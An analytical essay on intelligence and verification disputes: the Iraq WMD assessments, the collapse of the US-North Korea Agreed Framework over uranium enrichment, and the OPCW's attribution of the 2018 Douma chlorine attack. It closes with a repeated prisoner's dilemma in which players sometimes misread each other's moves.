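The Robb-Silberman commission considered it reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq. American intelligence had badly underestimated the Iraqi nuclear programme before the 1991 war, and analysts were determined not to repeat the mistake. But the commission criticised them for letting this suspicion become a presumption, until they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. The Security Council could require such proof as a condition for lifting sanctions, but that was a legal rule, and Iraq's failure to satisfy it did not show whether Iraq had the weapons.

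Sir John Chilcot's official inquiry into Britain's part in the war, published in 2016, reached a similar conclusion. It described an ingrained belief that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons, and found that neither Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee nor its policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq had none. It also found that ministers had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

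Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought the official inquiries too readily assumed that a wrong answer must have come from bad methods. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), he argued that the belief in Iraqi weapons came largely from a plausible reading of Saddam's behaviour. It was hard to see why a ruler with nothing to hide would obstruct inspectors and endure years of sanctions. Jervis agreed that the analysts had made serious errors, but thought better work would have made them less certain without leading them to the opposite conclusion.

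The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgments. The analysts all told it that they had not yielded to pressure, but this is fairly weak evidence, because few analysts would admit to bending their views and some might not notice that they had. One Energy Department analyst denied any pressure but also told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting" its programme.

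The commission also had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence. Paul Pillar, who had been the senior American intelligence analyst for the Middle East, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002, before the estimate was written, that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. A Senate committee reported in 2008 that the administration's statements on Iraqi weapons generally matched the agencies' estimates but left out important disagreements, including the one about the nuclear programme.

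Political pressure cannot explain the basic mistake because, as Jervis pointed out, the intelligence services of governments that opposed the war made it too. It better explains why the agencies' doubts did not reach the public. The estimate expressed only "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but Cheney's public statements were less cautious.

### Was the judgment reasonable at the time?

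Defenders of the assessments say that nearly everyone believed Iraq had banned weapons and that nobody could have known otherwise. This is a fair defence of suspecting, in 2002, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurds, had hidden a biological programme for four years, and had then kept inspectors out for almost four more. Even Blix thought that some anthrax might be left. Without Curveball's claims, an analyst could still reasonably have thought that Iraq probably had such weapons.

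The nuclear claim is much harder to defend. The IAEA had reported that by 1998 it had neutralised Iraq's nuclear programme, and a centrifuge plant is harder to hide than a few tonnes of chemicals. In 2002 the agencies could have looked up the dimensions of the rocket and checked the date on the Niger document. The experts who examined the tubes carefully concluded, correctly, that they were for rockets.

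By March 2003 inspectors had also gathered new evidence by following up tips from intelligence agencies. One tip led them to the documents in the scientist's home, but others led to sites with no banned weapons. Each failure was some evidence that Iraq had no weapons and stronger evidence that the agencies' sources were poor. The agencies should have reconsidered their estimate, but they kept defending it. In February the CIA listed 21 biological agents that it thought Iraq could use against the invading troops.

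The danger of such weapons could justify acting on a modest probability instead of waiting for certainty, but the Bush administration had told the public that there was no doubt. It also had a much less drastic way to reduce the risk, since the inspectors were already in Iraq and were asking for a few more months.

How much the errors contributed to the war depends on why the United States fought it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the main aim was to prevent Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. If so, the invasion rested mostly on the nuclear claim, which inspectors had done more to refute than any other. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, finds scholars divided between explanations like this one and the view that Washington wanted to preserve and extend its dominance. If the second view is right, accurate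 intelligence would have taken away the administration's best public argument but might not have stopped the war.

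## What followed when the United States accused North Korea of secret uranium enrichment?

In October 2002, an American envoy accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium for bombs. North Korea did have an enrichment programme, though it was probably less advanced than Washington feared. By mid-January 2003, the United States had stopped delivering fuel oil, North Korea had expelled international nuclear inspectors, and the agreement that had frozen North Korea's plutonium production for eight years had collapsed.

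### A freeze in return for oil and reactors

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. North Korea began with plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be separated chemically in a reprocessing plant. By the early 1990s it had a small working reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and was building two much larger reactors. In 1994 its technicians started unloading the small reactor's spent fuel without inspectors present. The Clinton administration reportedly planned an air attack on the site, although senior officials expected it to start a war. Former president Jimmy Carter then visited Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung offered to freeze the nuclear program, as Pollack (2003) recounts in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*.

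The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea shut down the small reactor and the reprocessing plant, stopped work on the larger reactors, and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze with seals and cameras. It also agreed to store about 8,000 spent fuel rods without extracting their plutonium. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and agreed to lead a consortium, KEDO, that would build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material. KEDO was supposed to finish them by 2003.

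The freeze mattered most for the unfinished reactors, which could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than 40 bombs at 6 kilograms each. But the agreement did not settle how much plutonium North Korea had already separated. Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* gives estimates of 6 to 8 kilograms from the State Department, 8 to 9 from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and up to 24 from analysts in other countries. North Korea did not have to fully explain its past production or open undeclared sites to inspectors until KEDO had completed a "significant portion" of the reactor project.

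### Kumchang-ri

This delay caused trouble in 1998, when American officials worried that a large excavation at Kumchang-ri might be a secret plutonium plant but had no right to inspect it yet. North Korea said at first that the site was for storing food, and demanded $300 million for a visit. It dropped the demand in March 1999. The United States offered a pilot project to grow potatoes and continued to send food aid, which it described as purely humanitarian. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection.

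A team of 14 Americans examined the site over three days that May and found a huge complex of empty tunnels. A second team visited a year later and found it unchanged, according to a State Department press release (2000). The inspectors concluded that it was not a nuclear site. Critics replied that North Korea could still convert it later, but the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, had argued at a briefing that the prospect of further visits would discourage this.

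The inspections worked because American officials knew where to look. A team could also learn a lot by walking through the tunnels, because a reactor needs a large space and a way to shed heat. The visits may have taught North Korea that it could demand something in return for access, but giving the food was much better than a war or the loss of the freeze would have been.

### The evidence of enrichment

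Centrifuges are much easier to hide than a reactor, and in 2002 American officials did not know where North Korea's might be. Since the late 1990s they had received reports that North Korea was trying to buy centrifuge parts. A national intelligence estimate in June 2002 described at least a research project. In July the United States learned that North Korea had sharply increased its purchases, and by September analysts had concluded that it was trying to produce enriched uranium on a large scale. The Arms Control Association's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program* (2007) sets out this sequence. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

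There was good evidence that North Korea had bought enrichment equipment. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, admitted in 2006 that Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had supplied North Korea with 12 to 20 complete centrifuges, along with designs and components. A former State Department official thought North Korea had probably imported components for 3,000 to 5,000 more. But an enrichment plant needs a full set of parts, and nobody outside North Korea knew whether the country had them all.

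Harrison (2005), in *Did North Korea Cheat?*, argued that the Bush administration had presented a worst case as a fact. He noted that in April 2003, French, German and Egyptian authorities stopped 22 tons of aluminium tubes on their way to North Korea, the first part of an order for 200 tons. The tubes matched the type Pakistan used in its centrifuges, so they were much better evidence of enrichment than Iraq's rocket tubes had been. But North Korea was still trying to buy them six months after the American accusation, so the order is stronger evidence of plans for a large enrichment program than of a finished plant.

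Harrison also doubted that North Korea had the skills or the reliable electricity to make bomb-grade uranium. He cited the physicist Richard Garwin, who calculated that 1,300 good centrifuges would have to run for three years to make the 60 kilograms needed for one simple bomb. Talking Points Memo reported that Mitchell Reiss and Robert Gallucci rejected nearly all of Harrison's case in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Reiss had worked at KEDO. Gallucci had signed the Agreed Framework for the United States, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a violation that had helped destroy it.

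Whether the purchases broke the Agreed Framework depended partly on its wording. Its detailed limits covered only plutonium, but North Korea also promised in it to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced "uranium enrichment facilities". Pollack points out that North Korea had no working enrichment plant to declare and may have wanted one to make fuel for the promised reactors. But the declaration made no exception for fuel. Even Harrison accepted that North Korea had violated the declaration by pursuing enrichment, and had therefore technically violated the Agreed Framework.

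### What did North Korea admit?

James Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, arrived in Pyongyang on 3 October 2002. He told Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan that the United States knew about the enrichment programme and would not improve relations until North Korea dismantled it. He presented no specific evidence. Kim called the charge a fabrication. North Korean officials then met through the night, and the next day Kim's superior, Kang Sok Ju, gave a different answer.

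Kelly said Kang had made it quite clear that North Korea was going ahead with a programme to make highly enriched uranium. When the story became public, American officials quoted Kang more bluntly, as saying "We have a nuclear weapons program and more", according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Discloses Secret Nuclear Arms Program*. North Korean officials said Kang had claimed only that their country was entitled to nuclear weapons and even more powerful ones. They also told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that their policy was neither to confirm nor deny that the programme had existed before President Bush took office.

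Oberdorfer reported that the Americans debated what Kang meant before deciding that he had confessed. They would hardly have needed to do so if he had spoken as plainly as the quotation suggests. But Kang apparently did not repeat the denial that Kim had given a day earlier. He may have been vague on purpose. In 2004 a North Korean general told Harrison that keeping the world guessing about enrichment "strengthens our deterrent posture".

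Even a clear confession from North Korea would not have settled the main question of how large its enrichment programme was. The programme could have been a few test machines or a factory with thousands of centrifuges, which would have been much more dangerous.

The timing of Kelly's visit made some people suspicious of his motives. Powell had known about the enrichment intelligence when he met North Korea's foreign minister in July, and still wanted talks to go ahead. In late August Japan's prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, surprised Washington with plans to visit Pyongyang. Harrison thinks American officials raised the uranium issue to scare Japan and South Korea away from reconciliation with the North. That motive may have hurried Kelly's trip, but it would not make the intelligence false. The September assessment, which made the programme look more serious than it had in July, may also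 have hurried the trip.

### How the freeze ended

Kang had also offered a deal, which North Korea's foreign ministry published on 25 October. North Korea would address American security concerns if the United States recognised its sovereignty, signed a non-aggression treaty and did not hinder its economic development. The Bush administration refused to negotiate because it did not want to reward a violation. Its officials were divided over what to do instead, and some had wanted to abandon the Agreed Framework long before Kelly's trip.

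KEDO suspended the oil deliveries on 14 November, at American urging. A week later North Korea declared that the agreement had collapsed, saying that the oil was the only promise the United States had kept. This was an exaggeration, since KEDO had begun pouring concrete for the first reactor in August, though the reactors were years behind schedule. The oil was the main benefit North Korea was receiving under the agreement, so once it stopped, North Korea had much less to lose by ending the freeze.

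On 12 December North Korea said it would restart its nuclear facilities because it needed the energy. The oil had supplied about 8% of its electricity, but the Yongbyon reactor was tiny and not connected to a grid, so the explanation was weak. Between 21 and 24 December North Korea removed or disabled the IAEA's seals and monitoring equipment, and on 27 December it announced that it would expel the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it withdrew from the NPT with immediate effect. It skipped the required three months' notice by treating the notice it had given in March 1993, and suspended that June, as still running.

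The Carnegie Endowment (2003) estimated that the 8,000 stored rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for five or six bombs, and that the small reactor could make enough for about one more each year. The Los Angeles Times' *First U.S., N. Korea Talks End in Confusion* reported that a North Korean official told Kelly in April 2003 that his country had "almost finished" reprocessing the rods. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

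### Second thoughts, and a surprise at Yongbyon

American officials meanwhile grew less certain about the uranium programme. In March 2003 Kelly told the Senate that it was probably only months behind the plutonium programme, although the CIA had estimated in November 2002 that the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating. Later CIA reports to Congress became vaguer and then stopped mentioning the programme. The Vindicator's *U.S. to raise estimate of suspected weapons* reported that in 2004 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the programme to be operational by the end of the year, while the State Department's intelligence bureau was the most sceptical.

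On 27 February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the US intelligence official responsible for North Korea, told a Senate committee that the agencies had only "mid-confidence" that the enrichment programme existed. AFP's *US Now Uncertain About North Korean Uranium Program* (2007) explains that "mid-confidence" means analysts can interpret the information in several ways or have not fully corroborated it. Many people thought DeTrani was retracting the accusation. He replied a few days later that the agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had sought an enrichment capability in the past, and at least moderate confidence that it was still doing so. The agencies were sure about North Korea's purchases but did not know what it had done with them.

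The agencies announced the lower estimate two weeks after North Korea had agreed to a new disarmament deal, so critics could suspect, as they had in 2002, that the agencies' judgement was shaped by political convenience. But there was also a good reason to lower the estimate, because if North Korea had been building a large plant in 2002, the United States might have expected to find further signs of it by 2007. The Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that intelligence officials still did not know where the programme was based.

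On 12 November 2010, North Korean scientists took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, into a new building at Yongbyon. He had long believed North Korea was enriching uranium, but he expected only a few small groups of centrifuges. He wrote in *What I found in Yongbyon and Why It Matters* (2011) that he was "stunned by the sight of 2,000 centrifuges" and an ultramodern control room. His hosts told him the plant made low-enriched fuel for a small reactor they were building nearby.

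Hecker's visit showed that North Korea's denials had been false and that Harrison had badly underestimated its engineers. They could not have learned to build such a plant in a few months, so the visit also supports the American claim that a programme existed in 2002. But the plant was newly finished, eight years after Kelly's accusation, so the visit doesn't show that North Korea was building a plant or making bomb-grade uranium in 2002.

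The size of the plant is also some evidence against the CIA's forecast. By Garwin's figures, 2,000 good centrifuges, if rearranged to make bomb-grade uranium, could produce about 30 kilograms a year. That is enough for one simple bomb every two years, or about one a year with a more efficient design. The CIA had expected two or more a year by about 2005. North Korea may have had other plants that it did not show Hecker, so the forecast may have been more accurate than it looks.

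### Was the response worse than the violation?

In March 2003, President Bush made the case for ending the agreement, saying that the United States had honoured its side while North Korea "was enriching uranium". On this view, a freeze on plutonium was worth little if North Korea was secretly opening another route to the bomb, and continued oil deliveries would have rewarded it for cheating. North Korea had also kept its spent fuel, so it could end the freeze at any time. In *The Domestic Politics of Implementation*, Aoki (2018) notes that the breakdown of this agreement and of later talks led many people to conclude that cooperation could not restrain North Korea's nuclear programme.

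The opposing argument is that the plutonium was the more urgent threat. In late 2002 North Korea's stored rods contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs, and it could be extracted within months. The CIA estimated that the uranium plant would not produce anything for at least three years. To punish a violation that might have produced bombs later, the United States stopped the aid it was providing in exchange for a freeze that kept North Korea from using the plutonium. Harrison wanted Washington to deal with the plutonium first and leave the uranium for a later stage of negotiations.

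The second argument is stronger, unless Kelly was right that the uranium program was only months behind the plutonium program, and no evidence since then supports him. North Korea had broken its word, as Bush said, but the freeze did not depend on trust, because inspectors at Yongbyon could see that the fuel rods were still there. As recently as February 2002, Powell had acknowledged that North Korea was keeping its commitments under the agreement, and on plutonium it continued to do so until after the oil shipments stopped.

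The long-term effect of the American decision is harder to judge. Pollack thinks North Korea might eventually have restarted its reactor anyway, though the oil cut-off made this much easier to justify. North Korea may also have had enough plutonium from before the freeze for one or two bombs, so it could perhaps have carried out the 2006 test without the stored rods. But that test would have used up much of its arsenal, and the rods removed that difficulty.

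The United States could have continued the oil shipments while it pressed for access, as it had at Kumchang-ri. But it didn't know where the enrichment programme was, so it would have had to rely on North Korea to say where the centrifuges were, and North Korea might well have refused or shown inspectors only some of them. Even then, the plutonium would have stayed under seal for as long as North Korea still wanted the oil.

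## Can an international body settle who used chemical weapons in Syria?

International investigators in Syria had to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, whereas the inspectors in Iraq and North Korea had only to report what they found at particular sites. The investigators concluded several times that Bashar al-Assad's air force had dropped chlorine or the nerve agent sarin on rebel-held areas. Assad's government denied it, and its ally Russia rejected the findings and used its veto in the UN Security Council to shut down one of the investigations. The argument was fiercest over an attack on the city of Douma in April 2018, because two inspectors disputed their own organisation's account.

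### Three bodies and a standard of proof

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply. Chlorine is legal for uses such as purifying water, but a cylinder of it dropped on a house is a chemical weapon. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under American and Russian pressure, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus.

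When reports of chlorine attacks followed in 2014, the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemicals as weapons, but the mission had no mandate to identify the attackers. In August 2015 the Security Council gave that job to a new body run by the UN and the OPCW, the Joint Investigative Mechanism. The mechanism blamed Assad's forces for three chlorine attacks and a sarin attack, and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent. It closed after Russia vetoed its renewal in the autumn of 2017.

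Western governments then turned to the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff investigate who carried out attacks. The Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later. It takes only cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission found use or likely use of chemical weapons and the Joint Investigative Mechanism reached no conclusion.

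In its report on Douma, the OPCW (2023) explains that its investigators are not a court and that only the member states can decide whether Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention. The investigators look for "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was responsible, which they take to mean a sufficient and reliable body of information. This standard is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and judges at the International Criminal Court apply one with the same name before they issue an arrest warrant. A finding at that level is a fair basis for sanctions or a criminal investigation, but a weaker one for an air strike.

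### The sarin at Khan Shaykhun

On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in the north-west. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days later. In October the Joint Investigative Mechanism reported that it was confident the Syrian government was responsible.

Syria had made sarin from a precursor called DF, and the OPCW had kept samples of DF from the stockpile that Assad gave up. Impurities in the sarin from Khan Shaykhun matched those samples, so the investigators concluded that the sarin had most likely come from that stockpile. Rebels could in theory have stolen some of the DF, so the match did not establish who had released the sarin. The investigators therefore also relied on evidence about aircraft and the bomb crater.

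Russia objected that no investigator had visited the town and that the crater could have come from a device on the ground. It could also point to hospital records that showed 57 patients arriving before the attack. The investigators could not say whether this indicated staging or bad record-keeping in an emergency. The missing site visit was a serious weakness. But samples the Syrian government had itself handed over from the town also contained sarin, so tampering by rebels could not easily explain the chemical findings. Russia also cast its first veto against renewing the mechanism two days before the investigators delivered their report, so flaws in the finished report cannot have been its only reason for opposing renewal.

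### Air strikes before inspectors

A year later, Douma was the last rebel-held city in Ghouta. Talks on its surrender broke down on 6 April 2018, and the government resumed its bombardment. On the evening of 7 April, rescuers found dozens of people dead in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof terrace. A similar cylinder lay on a bed in an empty building nearby. The rebels agreed to surrender the next morning.

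On 14 April, before any OPCW inspector had reached Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed a research centre near Damascus and a military site near Homs in response. The American government had said the day before that some of its information pointed to sarin as well as chlorine, but the OPCW's laboratories later found no sign of a nerve agent.

Inspectors reached the building where people had died on 21 April and the other one on 25 April. Syria and Russia, whose forces now controlled the city, had said the area was unsafe, and gunmen did fire on a UN security team sent in ahead of the inspectors. But Russian officers had toured the first building on 9 April, and Russian television had shown the visit. Chlorine gas disappears within hours, and residents had already buried the dead, so the inspectors never examined a body. They still did better than the UN experts on yellow rain,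 who never got into Laos, and they took more than 60 samples.

In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. The mission said it was only "possible" that the gas had come from the cylinders.

### Did the cylinders fall from the sky?

Syria and Russia said that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service, had staged the scene. A much better argument for this theory appeared in May 2019, when a group of academics sceptical of Western claims about Syria published a leaked "Engineering Assessment" by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had helped take measurements in Douma. He thought it more probable that someone had placed both cylinders by hand.

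Henderson's case about the roof terrace depended on how fast the cylinder would have landed. Ignoring air resistance, a cylinder dropped from 500 metres, the lowest height he considered, would land at 99 metres a second. In his simulations the cylinder went through the concrete. The real one was found resting over a hole, so he concluded that someone had laid it in an existing crater.

The attribution team's experts replied that his result ruled out only a drop from 500 metres or more. They calculated that the cylinder had hit the terrace at about 55 metres a second, which implies a fall of about 175 metres if it hit the floor directly. They also tested whether someone could have pushed the other cylinder off a neighbouring building. The tallest one nearby was 16 metres higher, so the cylinder would have reached about 18 metres a second, but it needed at least 50 to break through the roof.

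Critics doubted that a helicopter would have flown so low. Russia said that Syrian crews stayed above 2,000 metres over towns for fear of ground fire, and the team itself had earlier suggested a height of about 4,000 metres for a daytime attack elsewhere. The team answered that the Douma crews had flown after sunset and in heavy air traffic, and that the helicopters could operate at the lower height. This shows that a low flight was possible, though not that it was normal. But the damage to the roofs is more direct evidence of what happened that evening than the crews' usual practice is.

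Henderson also made a good point about the cylinder on the bed. It lay across the room from the hole in the ceiling with its valve intact, and he could not explain how it could have passed through the hole and ended up there. The hole was 166 centimetres long, while the team's experts put the cylinder and its metal frame at 167.5. They replied that the impact had bent the fins and torn the frame, shortening it to about 150 centimetres. They thought the cylinder could have hit the floor, turned over and bounced onto the bed. Their explanation of how it fitted is convincing, but the bounce is only a plausible reconstruction. Even so, someone staging the scene would have had more reason to leave the cylinder under the hole.

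Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Atieh (2023), also objected in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh* that concrete from the edge of the crater on the terrace contained traces of substances used to make TNT. He called this conclusive evidence that an ordinary munition had made the hole. But the city had been bombarded for weeks, so such traces are weak evidence of what made any one hole, and the team's ballistics expert judged that the damage did not look as if an explosive charge had caused it.

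### Was it chlorine, and did it kill them?

Chlorine gas reacts with wood, concrete and cloth and leaves chlorinated compounds behind. Household bleach leaves some of the same compounds, so the team looked for one that bleach does not produce. Bleach can attach three chlorine atoms to a phenol molecule but is not reactive enough to attach a fourth. Laboratories found the four-chlorine version, tetrachlorophenol, on a pillow cover and in wall paint near the bed, and in concrete from the room under the cylinder on the terrace. Some pesticides used to preserve wood also contain it, but always along with pentachlorophenol, which was absent.

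The inspectors had not collected that piece of concrete themselves, so Atieh's complaint about the handling of samples has some force there. It has much less force against the pillow cover and the paint, which they did collect. They also took conifer wood from both buildings, and it contained a pair of compounds characteristic of chlorine gas. This signature was not common knowledge even among chemists in 2018, so someone faking an attack with bleach would probably not have known to imitate it.

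The chemical evidence does not rule out that someone carried a full chlorine cylinder upstairs and opened it, so the ballistic evidence still matters. The two sides disagreed less about the gas than the public argument suggested. Russia said in 2019 that it did not dispute that the cylinders may have contained chlorine, and in 2021 the Syrian government called them "chlorine cylinders".

It is harder to establish how 43 people died. In June 2018 OPCW staff consulted German military toxicologists. The journalist Aaron Mate, who accuses the OPCW of a cover-up, reports in *‘Highly Protected’* that the toxicologists thought the evidence was inconsistent with chlorine, because the victims had apparently collapsed at once, in piles in the middle of rooms, and had foamed heavily at the mouth and nose without trying to escape. The Fact-Finding Mission left their opinion out of its 2019 report. Atieh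 points out that the mission also said it could not precisely link the deaths to a specific chemical.

The attribution team gave the question to a toxicologist who had not worked on the case and who studied anonymous accounts from 55 people. It also obtained two computer models of how the gas had spread. Chlorine pouring through the hole would have made the second floor deadly within one minute and the whole building deadly within three. The team estimated a concentration of at least 1,000 parts per million, and anything above 400 kills within minutes. Chlorine is heavier than air, so people in Ghouta had learned to climb during a chemical attack. The team thinks many victims left the basement and climbed towards the source of the gas, which this time was on the roof.

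This answers the objection that chlorine kills too slowly well, but it is a reconstruction. The team admitted that none of the symptoms was unique to chlorine, and without autopsies nobody can prove the cause of each death. There is stronger evidence against the claim that the bodies were brought from elsewhere. Images of the dead showed no wounds, and the stiffness of the bodies in the early hours of 8 April indicated that the victims had died no more than 9 to 16 hours earlier.

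### The inspectors who disagreed

The OPCW investigated the leak. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that Henderson had not been a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had played a minor supporting role. His team leader had told him not to contact outsiders, but he had enlisted university professors, misled them about his authority and given them highly classified files. A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, had left the organisation in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis, and had continued to discuss confidential material with former colleagues. Both men refused to cooperate with the inquiry, which found insufficient evidence that either of them had given the assessment to the website.

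A breach of confidentiality does not affect whether a calculation is right. The OPCW fairly pointed out that Henderson had not seen all the evidence, but it did not publish a detailed reply to his engineering analysis until 2023, almost four years after the leak. Even then, it had not published the three expert studies of the cylinders that its Fact-Finding Mission had commissioned.

The treatment of the toxicologists was worse. According to Mate, a tribunal of the International Labour Organization awarded Whelan damages and told the OPCW to withdraw its decision against him. The ruling concerned Whelan's punishment, not the cause of the deaths. During the case, the OPCW acknowledged that the final report had left out information from toxicologists, and Whelan was right to object to that. The mission could have reported that some experts doubted chlorine and explained why it disagreed. Leaving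 out their doubts made an honest difference of opinion look like a cover-up when the documents leaked.

### Who flew the helicopters?

If the cylinders came from the air, there were few suspects, because only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the sky over Douma. Flight observers recorded no helicopters there between 17:40 and 19:04 on 7 April. Between 19:00 and 19:23, five Mi-8/17 transport helicopters took off from Dumayr, an airbase 32 kilometres away, about eight minutes' flight at top speed. Observers saw all five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38, and 14 witnesses put the attack between 19:10 and 19:40.

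Russia flew the same type of helicopter in Syria and had forces at the Dumayr base. The team blamed Syria because the team had information that the helicopters at the base were Syrian and flew for the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit. It had also concluded that Syrian helicopters dropped similar cylinders on two other towns, Ltamenah in 2017 and Saraqib two months before Douma. It had no conclusive information that any other air force was flying the helicopters over Douma. Outsiders can check this part of the case least, since much of it comes from unnamed sources. Atieh suggested that the sources were hostile intelligence services.

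Syria and Russia argued that a chemical attack would have been pointless for an army that was about to win. But the rebels surrendered within hours of the attack, and people who knew about the negotiations told investigators that it had played a key part in the decision to surrender.

The evidence strongly favours the conclusion that a Syrian helicopter dropped the cylinders. To stage the scene, people would have had to carry two chlorine cylinders, each weighing almost 300 kilograms with its frame when full, up the stairs of two buildings during a bombardment. They would also have had to find or make matching holes, and then either gas the residents or bring in dozens of unwounded bodies. Syria produced no evidence that anyone had done this. It also refused to let the team visit, and in July 2021 it reported that an air strike had destroyed both cylinders, which it had earlier said were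 in secure storage. There are real doubts about how one cylinder reached a bed and what caused individual deaths, but they weaken the official account much less than these difficulties weaken the claim that the scene was staged.

### What the attribution achieved

Russia refused to accept the attribution team, arguing that the OPCW's members had exceeded their powers by creating it, and gave the team no evidence. Atieh called the team illegitimate and noted that only 82 of 193 member states had voted for it, though those 82 made up more than three-quarters of the votes cast.

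In April 2021, after the team had blamed Syria's air force for the attacks on Ltamenah and Saraqib, OPCW members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* describes the step as unprecedented, but it was mild. Harsher measures binding on every country needed the approval of the Security Council, where in February 2017 Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over chlorine attacks. Russia could block penalties there, although it could not stop the OPCW's investigation. The choice of forum therefore determined what could follow from a finding, and proposals for an AI investigating body face the same choice.

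It is uncertain whether the threat of exposure deterred anyone. Analysts the team consulted noticed that reports of chemical attacks rose in early 2018, soon after the Joint Investigative Mechanism closed. But the government began its final offensive against Ghouta at the same time, which could explain the rise equally well.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to the OPCW. That month AFP reported that medics from Douma said the security services had forced them to deny the 2018 chemical attack there. Their accounts fit what the team had heard earlier about threats against medical staff, though witnesses may also feel pressure to please a new government. In January 2026 the team blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack that injured 35 named people in Kafr Zeita in 2016. The EU acknowledged the new authorities' help with the investigation,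 according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026).

Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that inspectors also found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons in May 2026, and in November identified equipment that had probably served to make or use them. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that inspectors confirmed in August that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July.

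Robinson argues in *The Wheels Come off the CW Narrative* that the entire story of Syrian chemical attacks was a deception meant to justify removing Assad. The undeclared weapons make this much harder to believe, because they show that Assad's government lied about having given up its arsenal, but they do not show who attacked Douma. Better evidence about Douma could come from the more than 100,000 pages of documents Syria has handed over, or from witnesses whom inspectors could not interview before.

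The attribution did not persuade Russia or bring Assad to trial. The Chemical Weapons Convention survived the dispute, and Syria remained a member. The most lasting result may be the evidence, which the OPCW passes to a UN body that prepares cases for criminal courts. Syria's foreign minister now says he wants those responsible to face justice. Prosecutors would have to meet a higher standard of proof than reasonable grounds, but they would start with samples and testimony that investigators collected while Assad was still in power.

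## When can rivals keep cooperating if they sometimes misread each other?

The suspicions that ended North Korea's oil shipments were correct, but Iraq was invaded over stockpiles that did not exist. A government that waits for certainty before it responds invites cheating, but if it responds to every suspicion, it will sometimes punish an innocent partner. Game theorists have studied a simplified version of this problem, in which two players meet repeatedly and each sometimes misreads what the other has done.

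### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma between two states, each chooses whether to cooperate by limiting its weapons or defect by building more. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A state scores more by defecting whatever the other side does, so if they play only once, both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

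If the same two states play repeatedly, a state that defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but the players in those tournaments always saw each other's moves correctly.

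Suppose that A and B both play tit for tat, and that in round 2 A's intelligence service wrongly reports a defection by B.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates, but A sees a defection | 3, 3 |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |

The feud continues until someone makes another mistake. If B overlooks A's defection in round 3, both cooperate in round 4 and the feud ends. If A instead misreads B's cooperation in round 3 as defection, both defect in round 4 and keep defecting. When mistakes in both directions are equally likely, both states cooperate a quarter of the time, both defect a quarter of the time, and they take turns defecting the remaining half. Each state then averages (3 + 1 + 5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2.25 points.

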